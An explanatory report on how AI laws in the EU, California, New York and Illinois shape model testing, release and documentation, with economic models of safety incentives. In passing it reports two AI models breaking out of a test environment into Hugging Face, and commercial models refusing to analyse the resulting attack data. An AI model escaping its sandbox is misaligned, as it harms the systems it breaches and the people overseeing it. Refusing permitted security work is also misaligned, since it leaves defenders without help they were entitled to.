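# How AI regulation changes the way developers test, release and document their models

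## The rules and the practices they aim to change

Governments began to regulate the developers of large AI models directly in August 2025, when the first duties for these developers under the European Union's AI Act took effect. Those duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. California followed in January 2026 with a law on frontier models, the most capable ones, which statutes usually define by the computing power used to train them. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws that start to apply in January 2027.

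These laws work mostly by requiring documents, and none requires a regulator to approve a model before release. The largest developers must write a safety framework that describes how they test for severe risks and what they do when a test finds one. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities and, in the EU, publicly describe their training data. Legislators hope that having to explain their practices will also lead companies to change them. It is hard to tell whether it does, partly because the large developers were already doing some of this before any law required it.

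### Three practices

Verifiable safety means safety claims backed by evidence that someone other than the developer can check. Illinois will provide an example from 2028, when independent auditors with access to a company's unredacted records begin reporting on whether it has followed its own safety framework. A developer's statement, in a document accompanying a new model, that internal testers found no meaningful help with biological weapons is not verifiable if the developer publishes neither the tests nor usable results and lets nobody else run the tests. The claim may well be true, but no outsider can tell. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, describes a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. California's law covers disclosure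 in far more detail than checking. A large developer must state how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it may lawfully report that none did.

In a compartmentalised release, different users, regions or functions get different access to a model, and access can be opened or closed for each separately. Anthropic released Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities, on restricted terms in April 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a US export control directive of 12 June closed Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, to people who are not US citizens. Giving a government laboratory early access to an unfinished model for testing does not count as a compartmentalised release, because the developer has not yet released the model. California's statute similarly excludes access given mainly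 for developing or evaluating a model from its definition of "deploy".

Documented provenance is a record of where a model's training data came from, or a mark showing that AI made a given output. The clearest example is the training-data summary that the AI Act requires providers to publish, using a template from the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them. The Act also requires a copyright policy, but this falls just short of documented provenance because it may describe in detail how a company's web crawlers respect publishers' opt-outs without disclosing what data the model was trained on.

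### What the laws require

The table compares the four laws. Its EU column follows a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini and, for thresholds and reporting times, CSIS. The state columns follow the statutes: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California law; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315.

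| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Providers of general-purpose AI models from 10^23 training operations; extra duties from 10^25 or by designation | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500m annual revenue | As California | As California |
| **Main duties** | Technical documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary; in the upper tier also testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Safety framework; report with each new model; summaries of risk from internal use | As California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
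| **Incident reports** | 2 to 15 days by type of harm (Code of Practice) | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | As New York |
| **Dates** | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026; older models August 2027 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
| **Top penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher; withdrawal or recall | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | As New York |

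An "operation" is one arithmetic step, and the total measures how much computing went into training. The EU's basic duties begin at a thousandth of the American threshold and its heavier ones at a tenth. CSIS, citing the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Those counts rely on outside estimates because developers seldom publish their training totals, so they are better treated as minimums.

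*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out the EU's basic duties for providers. A provider must document how it trained and tested the model and give that documentation to the AI Office on request. It must give downstream developers, the firms that adapt someone else's model to a particular use, enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a copyright policy and produce a summary of its training data. The European Commission applies these rules to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

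Open-source models get a partial exemption. Their developers do not have to keep technical documentation or inform downstream developers if the licence lets people freely use, modify and distribute the model, and if the weights (the trained parameters) are published along with information on architecture and usage. They still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. An open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, does not qualify if its licence forbids any of those freedoms. Models in the upper tier, which the Act calls "systemic risk", do not qualify under any licence.

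Providers in that tier must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm (SpringLex's copy of *Article 55*, 2024). They must also assess and reduce EU-wide risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Providers that have not signed must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

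The Code comes closer to verifiable safety than the Act does, because it commits signatories to outside evaluation. But a provider may skip the outside evaluator if its new model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the provider cannot find suitable experts. Even with these exceptions, the requirement was contentious. CSIS reports that industry thought the clause went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

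American state legislators also debated whether to require outside evaluation, and only Illinois kept the requirement. An early version of New York's bill included it, as did California's for some weeks in 2025, but both states dropped it before the governors signed. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, describes Illinois's audit duty as having no analogue in the other two states. The auditor may not hold a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), suggests that the audit duty may mark the next phase of regulation, a move from disclosure to verification.

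Under the Illinois statute, an auditor examines whether a company has complied with the law's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own safety framework. A company that faithfully followed a weak framework would pass. The audit can therefore verify that a company did what it promised, but not that its model is safe.

The state laws are otherwise nearly identical. All three define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The EU's list of risks is wider and includes large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. In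 New York, a company's framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each item, while in California it need only describe how the company approaches each one. New York's law also lets the state's regulator write further reporting rules and exempts universities' academic research.

None of these state laws requires developers to document their training data. A separate California law has required developers of generative AI systems to post such documentation since January 2026, according to the legislative digest reproduced by CalMatters. The EU has also required AI-generated content to be marked since August 2026, with a short transition for older systems.

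The state laws are less settled than their texts suggest. An executive order of December 2025 created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House has asked Congress to override them. Illinois also lets developers satisfy its law by meeting designated federal requirements that are at least as strict, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California and New York allow something similar, but only for incident reports. Developers therefore have some reason to wait before investing in compliance with a duty that starts in 2028.

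### How a rule reaches a developer's decisions

Fines are the most obvious way for these rules to change what developers do, and they are far larger in the EU than in California or New York. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the EU maximum is €600 million. California can seek at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of a year's sales for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 0.2% for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold. New York originally set its penalties at $10 million and $30 million, but the 2026 amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The statutes do not specify how to count violations, so a long-running breach could cost more than these figures suggest. The penalty clauses of the state laws name only large frontier developers. A company below the revenue threshold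 that trains a frontier model must still report incidents and publish basic information, but it faces no civil penalty under those clauses if it fails to.

Regulators must also learn of a violation before they can fine a developer, so the laws rely on insiders and customers to report problems. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers or violations. The AI Office has opened complaint channels for the public, downstream developers and whistleblowers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

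The second channel is the company's own promises, and for the American laws it may matter more than the size of the fine. A company that breaks a voluntary safety framework usually faces criticism at most. Under SB 53, the company must publish a framework, and failing to comply with it is a violation for which the attorney general can sue. False or misleading statements about compliance are a separate violation, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The state thus enforces standards that the company wrote. The EU's approach is milder. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission takes commitments in the Code of Practice into account when it sets a fine.

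This arrangement makes it riskier for a company to ignore a promise, but also riskier to make a precise one. A company that used to write "we will not release a model that passes this test" has a reason to write "we will consider appropriate safeguards" instead. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A framework that has grown longer since 2025 therefore does not necessarily commit the company to more.

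The heaviest threat to developers is losing a market. The AI Office may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier publicly reminded developers of this. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the public reminder as new. New York and Illinois bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, although the specific penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day. A developer that finds a market's rules too costly or too uncertain may also choose to keep a model out of that market or offer a reduced version there, which results in a compartmentalised release that legislators did not ask for.

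AI laws affect firms they don't mention when buyers ask those firms for proof that they follow the rules. A bank that buys a chatbot, for example, asks the vendor how the model was tested, and the vendor asks the model's developer. In *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, the lawyers Peltz and Lawrence (2025) told New York businesses that most of them would fall outside the act but might feel its effects through vendor diligence, the checks a company runs on its suppliers. Such requests have a firmer legal basis in the EU, because downstream developers need the model provider's documentation to meet their own obligations. Buyers can keep asking after a regulator's attention has moved elsewhere. They can also ask when no law applies, as banks were questioning their suppliers long before 2025.

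It is not yet clear how hard the EU will press developers through any of these channels. The AI Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are in effect structured conversations with providers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

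### When to credit a change to a rule

Suppose a developer publishes its first outside safety evaluation in October 2026, two months after the AI Office gained the power to fine. The AI Act may have prompted the evaluation, but showing that it did would require evidence on the timing, on developers who faced no such rule, and on what else was happening that autumn.

Timing is the easiest part of the test to meet, but many practices fail it because they existed before anybody expected the law. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice. Twenty companies had signed the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. The existence of a framework at one of these companies in 2026 is therefore not evidence that SB 53 had an effect, but a new section on the risks of internal use,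 which the law specifically requires, might be.

Companies also prepare before a law takes effect, which makes it harder to say when its influence begins. Each law is proposed, signed, first imposes duties and first allows fines on different dates, and an analyst free to choose among them will usually find one that fits. The choice should depend on how the law is thought to cause the change. A change driven by fear of EU fines should appear around August 2026, and one driven by the wish to satisfy the Code of Practice about a year earlier.

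A comparison group shows what developers would have done without the rules. The laws unintentionally create several, including developers just below the thresholds of 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue, and models sold in the United States but not in the EU. The most useful comparison may come from the AI Act's treatment of older models. A provider has no duties until August 2027 for a model it launched in July 2025, but has duties from the first day for one it launched that September. Comparing two models from the same company rules out differences between companies, but newer models are also more capable, and a company might document them better for that reason alone.

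All of these comparisons suffer from spillover. A developer that writes one safety framework for California will probably not write a laxer one for Texas, and it may apply the EU's documentation template to models the Act does not cover. The unregulated group then changes along with the regulated one, and an analyst who sees no gap between them could conclude that the rule had no effect when it had changed both. Comparing companies above and below a size threshold has a different weakness, since those above it are richer, more closely watched and more likely to have safety teams already.

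The hardest part of attributing a change in practice to regulation is ruling out other causes, and 2026 had many. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had, on their own, broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. The AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August. If OpenAI tightened its testing that autumn, the break-in and the regulator are both plausible reasons, and the company's own account of its motives would not establish which one led to the change. Restricted access to Mythos has an even more obvious explanation, which is what the model could do to other people's software. Competition can lead developers to release faster or to seek a reputation for care. Customers may ask for audits because of a law, or because a supplier's model has just caused trouble. The US government also set up voluntary testing before release, through an executive order in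 June 2026.

Practice may also have shaped the rules. CSIS attributes the similarity between laws and company frameworks to "coevolution", in which the same developers, researchers and advocacy groups helped draft most of them, and the bills that passed were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. Close agreement between a statute and a company's behaviour could therefore equally mean that the company moved towards the statute or that the legislature copied the company.

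A rule is most clearly the cause of a change when the change closely matches what the rule requires or where it applies. When a provider that had published nothing comparable releases a training-data summary that follows the AI Office's template, the change is hard to attribute to competition or a security scare. The same is true of a filing that only one state requires, or a delay confined to the one region where a duty applies. General improvements, such as more testing or longer reports, could more easily have other causes, so linking them to a rule requires a good comparison group.

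Clear evidence that a rule caused one change does not show that it caused any other. A provider may complete the template because the AI Act requires it but collect data exactly as before, and a company may describe its tests more fully without running new ones. Evidence about documents is much easier to find than evidence about conduct, partly because all three states exempt incident reports and internal-use risk summaries from public-records requests and give the public only anonymised, aggregated accounts of the incidents.

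## Economic models of how developers respond to rules

Some economists and computer scientists use economic models to study the effects of rules without waiting for evidence from developers. They specify what a developer earns, what safety costs it and what a rule requires, then work out how a profit-maximising developer would respond. These models can show that a rule might push developers in a direction legislators did not intend, and which quantities determine that direction, but they cannot show that any law has changed anything.

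### Sharing the work of safety

A general developer trains a model, and a downstream developer adapts it, for example into a tool for medical screening. Both can make the product safer, and both earn money from it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), later published in PNAS, examines what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both developers.

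They set the problem up as a game with a fixed order of moves. The regulator announces the minimum levels, or floors, and the two companies agree on how to split the revenue. The general developer then brings the model to a safety level β₀. The downstream developer raises it to a final level β₁, and the product goes on sale. Either company may walk away, in which case neither earns anything. Their payoffs, meaning revenue minus costs, are:

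U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, δ is the general developer's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work for each company. The squared terms make each additional unit of safety more expensive than the last. This simple version leaves out performance and assumes customers pay more for a safer product.

A numerical example based on the paper's model shows how a rule can backfire. Let r be 4, let the companies split the revenue equally, with the split fixed, and set both costs to 1. Each company then receives 2 for every unit of final safety. The downstream developer moves last, so its choice is calculated first. Adding x units costs it x² and earns it 2x, so its best choice is to add 1 unit, however much safety the general developer has provided. The general developer has the same costs and revenue per unit,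 so it also invests 1. Final safety is 2, and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3.

Now suppose the regulator requires a final safety level of 1.8 from the downstream developer alone. This rule lowers safety from 2 to 1.8, even though the market already exceeded the required level. The general developer can now invest nothing, because the downstream developer must then reach 1.8 by itself to sell the product. Doing so costs the downstream developer 1.8² = 3.24 and brings in 3.6, so it stays in business with a payoff of 0.36. The general developer collects 3.6 without spending anything.

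Without the rule, the general developer would have earned 2 instead of 3 if it had invested nothing, because the downstream developer would still have added only 1. The floor lets the general developer free-ride, since the law now guarantees that someone else will do the work.

| Floors | General developer's safety level (β₀) | Final safety (β₁) | General developer's payoff | Downstream developer's payoff |
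|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Downstream 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Downstream 2.3 | 0.16 | 2.3 | 4.58 | 0 |
| Upstream 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.40 |
| Upstream 1.2 and downstream 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.16 | 3.39 |

With these numbers, only downstream floors between 1.5 and 2 reduce safety. Below 1.5, the general developer does better by investing as before. Above 2, the floor raises safety beyond its previous level, but the general developer still leaves nearly all the work to the downstream developer. At a floor of 2.3, the general developer contributes just enough to keep the downstream developer from dropping out.

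Floors of 1.2 upstream and 2.3 downstream work much better, because safety rises to 2.3 and both companies earn more than they did without any rule. An informal agreement could not have achieved this, because once the general developer had invested 1.2, the downstream developer would have earned slightly more by adding 1 unit than by adding the promised 1.1. Laufer and colleagues describe such regulation as a commitment device, and suggest that it may help explain why some companies ask to be regulated. But the companies' profits in the illustration peak at floors of 2 and 4, where each earns 4, so they would have no financial reason to want anything stricter.

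The paper proves that, for any fixed split of revenue in which both companies get something, some weak downstream floor reduces safety, and some pair of slightly higher floors on both companies benefits both. In the full game, the companies negotiate the split after the regulator has announced the floors, so a rule can also change the split. Floors can still backfire in this version. The paper works through one case, and simulations with three other standard bargaining models gave the same result. The danger grows with the general developer's share. If it received only a quarter of the revenue in the illustration, the harmful range would shrink to floors between 1.75 and 2.

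A richer version of the model also lets companies invest in performance. In its example, with one general developer and three downstream developers, a floor on the downstream developers alone reduced safety in two of the three domains. A floor on the general developer alone raised safety slightly in all three.

The new laws bind mainly general developers, so the backfiring case is more a warning against moving those duties downstream than a forecast of the laws' effects. The regulator in the model also sets the minimum, whereas companies write their own safety frameworks. If a general developer in this game could choose its own minimum, it would pick 1, the level it had already planned.

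### When downstream developers make up the difference

Whether weak rules backfire depends on how a downstream developer reacts to receiving a less safe model. In the game above, the developer adds the same amount of safety however safe the model already is, unless a rule forces it to add more. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) assumes a different reaction, and under that assumption weak rules do not backfire.

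In Tsoy's example, competing travel agencies use the same model in their customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money and damages its reputation. Both the general developer and the agencies can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training. The general developer invests first, then negotiates an access fee with each agency. The agencies then decide how much training to add and compete for customers.

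In this model each additional training example costs an agency the same amount, while its benefit shrinks as examples accumulate. An agency therefore has a target and buys whatever is missing:

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

The agency invests k toward a target of k_m, and n^ρ is the value to the agency of the general developer's n examples. The exponent ρ is below 1 because general training data transfers imperfectly to a particular business. If the target is 100 and the general developer's work is worth 30, the agency adds 70. If the general developer cut its contribution to 10, the agency would add 90 and customers would notice no difference. A floor of 80 on the final product would therefore give the general developer no new chance to free-ride, since the agency already makes up any shortfall. A floor of 120 would raise safety because it is above the agency's target.

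Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier result to the quadratic costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and to its lack of explicit downstream competition and bargaining. The formulas suggest that the shape of the costs matters a great deal, because downstream developers will fill a shortfall completely if the cost per unit stays constant but leave part of it unfilled if that cost rises steeply as the shortfall grows.

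The same mechanism could undermine rules for general developers. If a rule raised the general developer's contribution from 30 to 50, the agencies would cut theirs from 70 to 50. This would shift safety work and its cost to the general developer without making the final product safer. An auditor could correctly report that the general developer was doing more safety work, even though the people using the chatbots were no safer. In Laufer and colleagues' game, by contrast, the upstream floor of 1.2 did improve the final product.

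Tsoy also finds that competition leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, since each wants lower accident costs than its rivals. The general developer may invest too little, because it negotiates its fees after paying for the safety work and receives only part of the value that work creates. Strict minimum safety standards raise safety but reduce profits, and may cause agencies to stop using the model or its developer to leave the market.

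These results concern everyday errors such as toxic replies and unqualified advice. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the subject of the American state laws. A travel agency has good reason to fix a chatbot that misquotes its refund policy, but much less reason to pay for tests of whether the underlying model could help somebody make a weapon. Tsoy's model also assumes that the agencies are alike and that enforcement is perfect.

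To tell which account is more accurate, researchers would need to know how much downstream developers spend on safety before and after the model they build on becomes safer. Tsoy's account fits if that spending falls and the accident rate of their products does not change, while Laufer and colleagues' account fits if the developers do the same safety work regardless. To test for free-riding itself, researchers would also need to know how much the general developer spends on safety before and after a downstream duty begins, and how the two share revenue. Companies rarely publish any of this information.

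### Trying a model on a few people first

Both of these economic models assume that companies know how safe a product is, but developers often learn how safe a new AI model is only after people have used it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) start from this uncertainty and ask when a developer should try a model on a limited group (a form of compartmentalised release) before releasing it to everyone.

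One economic model has a single developer and two periods. In the first, the developer can release its product to the whole population or only part of it. A larger release is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is, but it also exposes more people to the harm. In the second period, the developer uses what it has learned to expand or withdraw the product. Some of the harm falls on people who never use the product, as when AI-generated content polarises an electorate, and this harm grows with the number of users.

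The developer and society weigh that harm differently. Let v be what a user gains from the product after subtracting any expected harm to that user, and let h be the expected harm that each additional user causes to each person in a population of N. Immediate release to everyone is right for society only if

(N + χ)h ≤ v

where χ is the developer's own exposure: 1 if it suffers like any household and 0 if it does not suffer at all. The developer, however, releases immediately whenever

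χh_d ≤ v

where h_d is its own, usually more optimistic, estimate of the harm.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that each user in a population of 1,000 gains 10 from a product but causes an expected harm of 0.02 to every person in the population. The total expected harm per user is about 20, which exceeds the gain, so the developer should run a trial first. A developer that counts only the harm to itself compares 0.02 with 10 and releases to everyone. A developer with no exposure to the harm would never run a trial, however dangerous the product.

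Developers therefore skip trials that society would want, and the trials they do run are too large. An optimistic developer places more value on the information from a trial because it expects good news, and it ignores most of the harm to outsiders. The gap between private and social choices widens if users overlook harm to themselves, because they then pay full price for a product that is worth less to them than they think.

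Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in an earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that the simplest remedy, banning high-risk products, is not enough, since developers would still test and deploy moderately risky ones on too many people. A regulator that decides only once, before release, whether to ban or approve a product also decides when it knows least, and might ban one that a small trial would have shown to be safe.

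Economists usually propose a tax equal to the harm a company causes others, so that the company treats the damage as its own. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a charge for actual damage works well if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. If the developer is more optimistic than the regulator, it expects a small charge and releases the model anyway. Liability has the same problem, and the damage may also be more than the company can afford to pay.

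The regulator could instead charge the tax in advance, using its own estimate of the harm and a correction for the developer's optimism. To calculate the correction, it would have to know what the developer believes. Pessimists would pay a lower tax, so every developer would have a reason to sound pessimistic. A regulator that cannot tell what developers really believe has to set one rate for everybody, and many trials will be the wrong size.

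The rule that Guerreiro and colleagues propose limits the number of users directly, in two stages. If the expected harm is low, the regulator allows full release at once. If it is high, the regulator permits a trial with a maximum number of users. After the trial it looks at the evidence and either permits general release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. The right size for the trial, up to a maximum of κ users, is

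μ = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))

where κ is the number of users at which the trial is certain to be informative, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how the chance of learning something grows as the trial expands. Λ compares the expected value of what the trial might teach with the net harm done by each person in it. If N is 1,000, κ is 100, α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.1, the trial should have 25 users. Somebody who put Λ at 0.15 would choose 56, so a moderate difference of opinion about the value of learning more than doubles the number of people exposed.

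In the model, the limit on users works even if the regulator does not know what developers believe. Every developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator and ignores most of the harm to others, so each wants at least as many users as the limit allows and ends up at the limit. A tax could achieve the same result only by confiscating the revenue of any developer that chose a different number of users, so it would effectively be a limit on users too.

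The model makes a strong case for staged testing, partly because it evaluates every outcome using the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is wrong about the risk and the developer is right, the "optimal" rule enforces the regulator's mistake. The model also assumes that both see the same trial results. In practice the developer would hold most of the data, so the regulator would need verifiable evidence of safety before it could make the second decision properly.

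The value of a trial also depends on being able to withdraw the product. If release is irreversible, a trial has no value in the economic model, and the regulator must make a single decision to approve or reject. This is a serious limitation for open-weight models, whose developers cannot recall downloaded copies. A developer could still test such a model through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but this may not show what people would do once they could remove its safeguards.

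Britain's Financial Conduct Authority similarly began letting firms try new financial products on limited numbers of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted such "sandboxes". Guerreiro and colleagues see Europe's bans and sandboxes for AI as closer to their rule than America's reliance on liability. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as an example of such a limited trial, but Anthropic chose that restriction itself. In the paper's model, a developer voluntarily restricts a release only if it expects to bear enough of the harm.

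Testing the theory would require comparing developers' private risk estimates from before release with the regulator's estimates and the harm that followed. It would also require measuring how much more developers learn from a trial with 10,000 users than from one with 1,000, and whether problems in the first months predict those that emerge over years. The simplest useful record would be a list of limited releases with the number of users in each, what the developer learned and whether it changed its plans.

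### What a definition of open source does to releases

Rules can also affect how much of a model a developer publishes. The AI Act partially exempts open-source models, which gives developers an incentive to meet the legal definition of "open source". *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how strong that incentive is.

They place openness on a scale from 0, where the developer releases nothing, to 1, where anyone can obtain and use every component. The law sets a threshold θ. A developer below it pays p, which stands for the cost of the duties that open models escape. Opening a model has costs of its own, since the developer gives up licence fees and has to prepare the model for publication. In return it gains reputation, saves on hosting and may benefit from a downstream developer's improvements. The developer is indifferent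 between staying closed and just meeting the definition when

p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

where δ is its share of the revenue from a closed model, α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after downstream work, ε is the reputational reward for openness and c is the cost of hosting. If p is any lower, the developer stays closed.

A stricter definition can therefore lead to less openness. If δ is 0.9, ε is 0.1, c is 0.01 and performance is 1 throughout, meeting a threshold of 0.2 costs the developer 0.36, and meeting one of 0.4 costs 0.72. If being exempt from the duties is worth 0.5 to the developer, it will open its model to meet the lower threshold, but under the higher one it will keep the model closed and accept the duties. In that case, the rule only adds to the cost of a closed model. If the threshold and the penalty are both very high, the developer withdraws from the market.

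A rule's effect also depends on the model's starting performance. A weak model earns little if it is kept closed, so its developer gives up little by opening it, and a well-chosen rule can leave both the general and the downstream developer better off. With a strong model, a rule can at most shift income to the downstream developer. Qiu and colleagues conclude that regulators should adjust the threshold and the penalty as models improve.

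The AI Act's exemption for open models does not cover models in the systemic-risk tier, so p does not depend on openness for them. Any effect of the exemption should therefore appear among less capable models.

The model's results depend most on the assumption that openness can be measured on a single scale. Actual legal definitions are based on particular components and licence terms. A developer that starts publishing its weights but stops sharing its training data might become more open under the legal definition but less open in another respect. To test the model, researchers would need to record weights, licences, data and code separately, and estimate both the cost of the duties and the revenue a developer loses by opening up. The clearest sign of an effect would be a cluster of releases that only just meet the legal definition.

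### Whom a closed model delays

Qiu and colleagues treat openness as a benefit and leave out misuse, the usual reason for withholding a model's weights. Withholding is meant to delay attackers and give defenders time to prepare. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, accepts that delay matters but asks who has to wait.

A government agency or a well-funded criminal group that cannot get access to a model may steal it, train a substitute on its outputs or use a foreign model of similar ability. A small hospital's security team may have none of these options. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding the model delays defenders more than it delays those attackers.

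The model gives each group a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute at any moment, with rates λ_S for sophisticated attackers and λ_D for defenders. Immediate release then adds

qe^(−λt)

to a group's expected capability at time t, where q is how useful the model is to that group and λ is the group's own rate. In Commey's baseline the rates are 0.95 and 0.70 a year, which correspond to average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have found a substitute. Release would have helped only the rest, so if the model is equally useful to both groups, it would have added 0.39 to the attackers' expected capability and 0.50 to the defenders'.

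The baseline rates are assumptions, and different rates can reverse the result. With an attacker rate of 0.2 and a defender rate of 1.5, release adds almost four times as much to the attackers as to the defenders. A model can also be more useful for attack than for defence. A third group, which Commey calls opportunistic attackers, has neither the skill nor the money to find a substitute, so release gives them nearly the whole benefit at once. A release may therefore do more harm than good even if defenders gain more from it than sophisticated attackers do.

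Commey compares four policies: hosted access under the developer's control, a period of trusted access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Early access for defenders helps only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The probability of that is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

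where μ is now the rate at which defenders deploy protection and τ is the length of their head start. With the baseline deployment rate of 2.5 a year, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 4, it succeeds 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would not get past one in nine. The length of a trusted access programme reveals little about its value unless one also knows how fast its members work.

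Safeguards on open weights can be worthwhile even though experts can remove them, because they may still stop opportunistic attackers. But they also hinder some legitimate security work, so whether they are worth having depends on how much casual misuse there would be without them.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and none was best in all of them. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of combinations, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they should not be read as probabilities. Controlled access, for example, was best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrow and 32.3% when they were wide. The assumed benefits of openness and the assumed losses from a failure of controlled access affected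 the ranking at least as much as the speed of substitution did.

The result about delay assumes that the groups find substitutes independently and at constant rates. One major release could break that assumption by making a substitute available to every group on the same day. Even then, access would be uneven. The Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running its open-weight model Kimi K3, which puts it out of reach of most small organisations.

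Existing measurements are close to the quantities in the economic model but don't capture them. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tests. This is the gap between release dates, and the time a criminal group needs to get a model working, or a hospital needs to use one to improve its protection, could be much longer or shorter.

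Commey lists what researchers would have to measure instead. They would need to know how long sophisticated attackers and different kinds of defenders take to obtain a usable substitute, and how long defenders then need to deploy protection. They would also have to estimate how many attackers act only because a model is public, how much harm those attackers do, how much additional defensive work wider access produces, and how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, commercial models refused to analyse the attack data, and its staff finished the job with an open-weight model on their own machines. Researchers cannot tell from one incident how common such refusals are. Developers and defenders would have to start keeping these records before a release, because nobody can reliably work out afterwards who was waiting for the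 model and what they would have done with it.

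## Comparisons of published safety frameworks over time

Most of the quantities in the economic models are private, but safety frameworks are public and companies revise them often. Anyone can compare two versions to see whether a company now promises more or less than before. These comparisons can help show whether the promises have become firmer and easier to check since the law began to require them, but they reveal little about whether companies keep their promises.

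Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other developers followed. No law required these documents, and the companies could rewrite them at will. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, points out that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no outside body could object or demand a reason. California has since begun to require a justification for each material change, and the EU's Code of Practice now requires a changelog.

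### Counting unannounced changes

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how fully companies' own accounts of their framework revisions describe what changed. The study's corpus contains 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with the changelogs, blog posts and marked-up copies that companies published to explain their revisions. Seven of the developers had issued more than one labelled version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these seven. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however loosely, from "must" down to "may".

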